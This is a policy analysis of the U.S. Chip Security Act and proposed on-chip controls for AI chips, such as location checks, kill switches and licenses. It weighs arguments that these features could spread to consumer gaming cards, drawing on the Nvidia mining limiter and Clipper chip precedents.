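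The broad scope mattered because location verification was only the first step. The bill also directed the Commerce Secretary to study ways of verifying workloads and modifying illegally acquired chips. The Secretary then had two years to require any additional mechanisms that seemed appropriate. A gaming card sold abroad could have ended up with the kind of monitoring that Shavit wanted to limit to data centers.

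A revised July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed the Secretary to narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centers. It also stated that nothing in the act directed the Secretary to require mechanisms on exports of other chips. But the narrowing was optional, so the RTX 4090 would have stayed within the definition if the Secretary did nothing.

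The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the bill as covering "advanced chips we export abroad", and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) refers to advanced AI chips. Neither phrase makes clear whether a fast gaming card would count. The budget office expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, which would be a small staff for tracking gaming cards worldwide.

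In June 2026, Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) still starts from whole control codes, but its definitions exclude chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", as well as ordinary CPUs and network switches. They also require the Secretary to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-center products, which the July draft allowed but did not require. Another June amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) contains the same exclusion.

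The exclusion has no performance limit, so it is more lenient toward gaming cards than BIS's designed-or-marketed test. Under the amendment, future gaming cards as fast as an H100 would stay exempt even if a buyer filled a data center with them. The wording is slightly loose, since the exclusion defines a "covered integrated circuit" while the obligations apply to a "covered integrated circuit product", but the order to keep revising the definition makes the intention clear enough.

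The exclusion matters to owners of gaming cards mainly because the amendment would let the Secretary keep a list of the location and current user of every covered product abroad. The amendment is less strict about the mechanisms themselves, since on-site audits or written confirmations from a trusted American company could satisfy the requirement, and some chips might need no new feature. It also drops the two studies of workload checks and chip modification, though it still lets the Secretary examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use.

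Under the amendment's rules of interpretation, nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms on exported chips not designed or marketed for AI data centers, or to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. It also does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches and location checks that would involve physical changes to the hardware.

The word "direct" means that these rules limit what the amendment commands, but do not forbid the Secretary to do the same things under another law. The list also preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers, including those under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could therefore try to use its ordinary licensing powers to make a security mechanism a condition of exporting a powerful gaming card. A requirement for cards sold inside the United States would be harder to justify under that Act, which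 is mainly about exports, and would probably need a different legal basis.

As of early December 2026, the bill was close to passage. Lawmakers had moved in July to put three export-control measures into the defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was still part of the negotiations in November (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

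On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes his approval as the last one negotiators needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the package could come out within days. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocate of the measures, was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The legal position of gaming cards depends on whether the final text keeps the June definitions.

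## The criticism that these features would spread to personal devices

In April 2024, the security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) compared the on-chip mechanisms described in reports by CNAS and the research organization RAND to digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection that sellers use to restrict what buyers can do with films and games. Under both reports' schemes, a GPU would check for a signed license before doing its work, so somebody other than the owner would decide what the device may do, as with DRM.

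Rohlf mainly doubted that the mechanisms would withstand a government determined to break them, but also argued that they would offer no protection unless every GPU above the legal performance limit had one. Otherwise, an adversary such as China would buy the chips without them. This argument is also the best reason to expect the mechanisms to spread to consumer chips. If gaming cards can do the work of a controlled chip, exempting them would leave a way around the controls.

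A month later, Jai Vipra made a more political case in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. Vipra warned of "function creep", the extension of a technology beyond its original purpose, as when police adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. Vipra expects the controls to fail in their main purpose by pushing China into making its own chips, while governments and companies keep the power over hardware they gained.

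The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argues in *The battle for Ring Zero* (2022) that nobody knows how to build a computer that can run every program except the harmful ones. Engineers can only build one that is able to run harmful programs but refuses to, and such a machine has to treat its owner as a potential attacker. Doctorow was writing about Palladium, a 2002 Microsoft proposal to put a sealed second processor in every PC. The processor would have recorded what software the PC loaded and reported this to others on request, a process called remote attestation.

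Few critics address Shavit's or CNAS's text directly, and those who do mostly write about other dangers, such as hacking and American dominance. Doctorow's essay predates both texts, and the large digital-rights groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, do not seem to have taken a position on either. The case that the features would reach personal devices therefore has to be pieced together from several critics. It involves four routes: gaming cards could eventually exceed a fixed legal limit, manufacturers could reuse designs and firmware across their products, dangerous training could come to need less computing power, and someone could use an installed feature for a new purpose.

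### Gaming cards that outgrow a fixed limit

In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defended chip regulation in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000 and says that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, H100 performance would cost $2,000, about the price of a top gaming card, in a little over eight years. Any fixed limit on raw performance will eventually cover ordinary PCs. The RTX 4090 has already crossed BIS's limit, though this led to a notice requirement for exporters, not a mechanism on the card.

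A reader of Astral Codex Ten predicted that regulators would also tighten the limit to cover more chips, because chipmakers would design products just below it and those products would become the cheapest way to train AI. BIS has already done this once, when it rewrote its 2022 limits in 2023.

Another reader had built a desktop computer from old server hardware in 2016 because it was much cheaper than new parts of the same power. On-chip controls could reach homes the same way, without any change in the law. If data-center chips follow CNAS's design, their security modules will still be in them when they reach the second-hand market. A hobbyist who bought one could use it only as long as the issuer kept renewing its license.

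Lawmakers can close this route for new gaming cards by defining chips by their market instead of their speed, as the June 2026 amendment to the defense bill does. This protection relies on the law alone, with no technical barrier, and the pressure to weaken it would be greatest just when gaming cards became good enough at AI work to matter.

### Shared designs and firmware

CNAS cites the iPhone and anti-cheating systems in games as evidence that on-chip mechanisms work in mass-market products. The same examples show that personal devices already contain similar mechanisms.

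Apple's Secure Enclave is a protected section of the processor that guards cryptographic keys. Apple lists it in every iPhone since the 5s and in most iPads, Macs, watches and HomePod speakers. The keys to the owner's data stay in the device, but an iPhone will load only an operating system signed with keys that Apple holds, and the owner can't refuse this check. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents the Secure Enclave as the model of a good mechanism, one that deters theft and puts the customer's privacy first.

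Doctorow uses Apple as a warning. He says eight years' worth of Secure Enclaves had flaws that Apple could not patch. Apple also blocked rival app stores and, under pressure from the Chinese government, removed VPNs, which are privacy tools, from its App Store in China. The enclave did not remove the apps itself, but iPhones accepted only apps that Apple had authorized, so users could not easily get VPNs elsewhere. This suggests that a lock that protects owners from thieves can also make them dependent on the company that holds the signing key, and on any government that can influence it.

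The owner of a PC has more choice about its Trusted Platform Module. The owner can usually switch the module off, but games that require it will then not run. The game's publisher decides which reports from the module to accept. Doctorow predicted in January 2022 that the fight against cheating would move into secure processors, and two years later CNAS wrote that many multiplayer games worked with the module. No government ordered this. Doctorow worried that gamers would come to want computers that control their owners, because cheating ruins games.

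Nvidia has gone further and restricted what owners could do with a gaming card. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, leaving few for gamers. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver software for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. At the same time, Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners. It said it was not limiting cards it had already sold, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported.

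Buyers could not refuse the mining limit on the RTX 3060, because the card accepted only drivers and firmware that Nvidia had signed, and at first every driver contained the limit. Then, in March, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the full limit. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted this driver because its signature was genuine, and that Nvidia could not recall it. Some checks still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

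Nvidia restored the limit on RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May by making them require newer drivers, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. It also extended the limit to every card in the RTX 30 series except the 3090. The mining-software company NiceHash then bypassed it on all but two of the restricted models, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported.

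Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A month later, Nvidia dropped the mining limit without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed on a related currency from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations a second.

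The episode is good evidence for this route, since Nvidia used software to restrict one kind of computation on a gaming card and then extended the restriction to most of a product line. It is weaker evidence that such restrictions last. Nvidia imposed the limit for its own reasons and could drop it when they no longer applied, whereas a limit required by law would stay until lawmakers repealed it.

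Cost also affects which features would spread. Rohlf points out that security circuitry takes up chip space that could hold more processing cores, so a maker of gaming cards has little reason to add CNAS's hardened module unless it has to. Cheap features are more likely to spread, such as a license check in the driver, which costs almost nothing per card. These features restrict ordinary owners more than the people the rules are meant for, since a license check might well stop a teenager with a gaming PC but not a smuggler with a laboratory.

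### Training that needs less computing

CNAS wrote in a December 2024 paper that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware, and less advanced hardware, to reach a given dangerous capability. Export controls meant to keep that capability out of reach therefore "must steadily grow in scope". CNAS presents this as an argument for on-chip mechanisms, which could restrict dangerous uses without affecting other users. But a mechanism limited to data-center chips would have the same problem, because it would miss gaming cards once they were powerful enough for the dangerous capability.

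At least one group of advocates has drawn that conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Data-center chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt them. According to Alexander, the plan estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan proposes considering a cap on production, with tradable permits, or a redesign of consumer chips so they could not train AI. At current growth rates, Alexander expects that point in the mid-2030s.

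Alexander replies to the critics that nobody would need a license for a laptop and that, at worst, buyers would pay a tax until manufacturers redesigned the chips. Several readers feared the redesign more than the tax, and one called it "DRM on my hardware". Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying matrices, so a chip that could not train a model at all would be of little use for games either.

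A manufacturer could do the redesign in two ways. It could make the chip slow at large-scale training, for instance by restricting its memory or its links to other chips. The owner would lose some performance, but nobody else would gain control of the chip. Alternatively, the manufacturer could make the chip detect training, as the RTX 3060 detected mining, and block it. Doctorow's objection applies fully to this second design. Alexander's summary of Plan A does not specify which design the plan would use.

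This route is more speculative than the others because it depends on forecasts about algorithms and economic growth. It is also the only one where supporters of chip regulation have openly proposed changing consumer chips in general. Plan A's trigger may come too late. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, 0.5–1% of the world's devices would be enough, even if production had not grown.

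### New uses for installed features

CNAS considers it an advantage that the features "need not be used immediately" once installed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) similarly argues that an off-switch would be especially valuable if AI risks changed quickly. Critics object to installing features before they are used, arguing that an unused feature attracts little opposition and that the chips will already be in place by the time someone finds a use for it.

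Defenders reply that engineers can limit what a feature reveals or who can use it. CNAS relies on trusted execution environments to keep users' work private. thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, disagrees in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. thedavidsj spent many months looking for a way to pick out only the very risky uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. "Shavit hoped for such a mechanism, and so did I", thedavidsj writes, but the search led to the conclusion that there probably was none. Even *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which favors licensing, lists sufficient privacy for chip owners among the unsolved problems.

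Open designs, such as the processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, would let outsiders check for hidden functions. This partly answers Vipra's worry that the United States could build in backdoors known only to itself, provided someone can confirm that the finished chips match the published design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that several parties could hold the authorization jointly, which would make it harder for one government to switch off chips alone. These measures guard against secrecy and unilateral action, but they do not let the owner refuse, and they do not help if all the key holders agree on a new rule.

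Privacy rules are even easier to remove. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, notes that the plan has elaborate arrangements to keep both countries in the deal but none to make them honor its promise not to store some consumers' conversations with AI, which the critique calls "completely detachable". One of Plan A's authors replied that governments could turn authoritarian under the rival plans too. This is a fair defense of Plan A against its rivals, but the author thereby concedes that the promise depends on the governments that make it.

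### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

Nvidia, which would have to build most on-chip controls, has made the best-known objection to them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had made for the Chinese market. Days later, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes it to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and likened it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

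Nvidia had sales to protect. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* observes that foreign competitors stand to gain if customers associate American chips with built-in enforcement. But the security argument does not depend on Nvidia's motives. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also makes this argument, and adds that the United States and its allies use the same chips in hospitals and critical infrastructure.

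Reber also distinguished hardware switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Nvidia has not always kept to that distinction. Its mining limit was software that users did not control, and the company says it will require some foreign cloud companies to run its location tool, which began as an optional service.

Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted calls, but the government kept a copy of the keys so that investigators could listen in. The director of the FBI personally asked the head of AT&T to put it in the company's phones, according to BRG's *Nervous System*, and AT&T agreed on condition that the system become a national standard. The public reaction was immediate and hostile. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious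 flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes the flaw as a way for outsiders to get in, which is not what Blaze showed.

Only one commercial phone ever contained the Clipper chip. The government held the keys, but customers could buy another phone, and they did. Clipper's failure is less reassuring than it may seem, because if the law required a mechanism in every chip above some limit, as Rohlf says an effective law must, buyers would have no comparable product to switch to. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the matter, also invoked Clipper and asked whether consumers "truly own the products they purchase".

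CNAS accepts that Clipper was a bad design and contrasts it with the Secure Enclave. It argues that Clipper gave officials access to private data, which a good mechanism would not do. This distinction is sound when the concern is what a feature reveals, but it has less bearing on an operating license, which can stop a chip without reading anything on it.

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the Chip Security Act and defends a narrower feature that checks a chip's location by timing a signal. In *The Chip Security Act*, it argues that this is nothing like Clipper because the software cannot read a chip's data, see what it is computing or switch it off. Those claims hold for software that only times a signal. The fund also stresses that location checks need no new hardware. That makes them safer than a built-in switch, but also easier to extend to any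 gaming card that can sign the reply.

The fund's other assurances depend on the law. It writes that chip companies would hold the location data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June amendment would let the Commerce Secretary keep a list of covered chips abroad. The fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be "construed as requiring" them. Neither that wording nor the similar wording in the June amendment bans kill switches.
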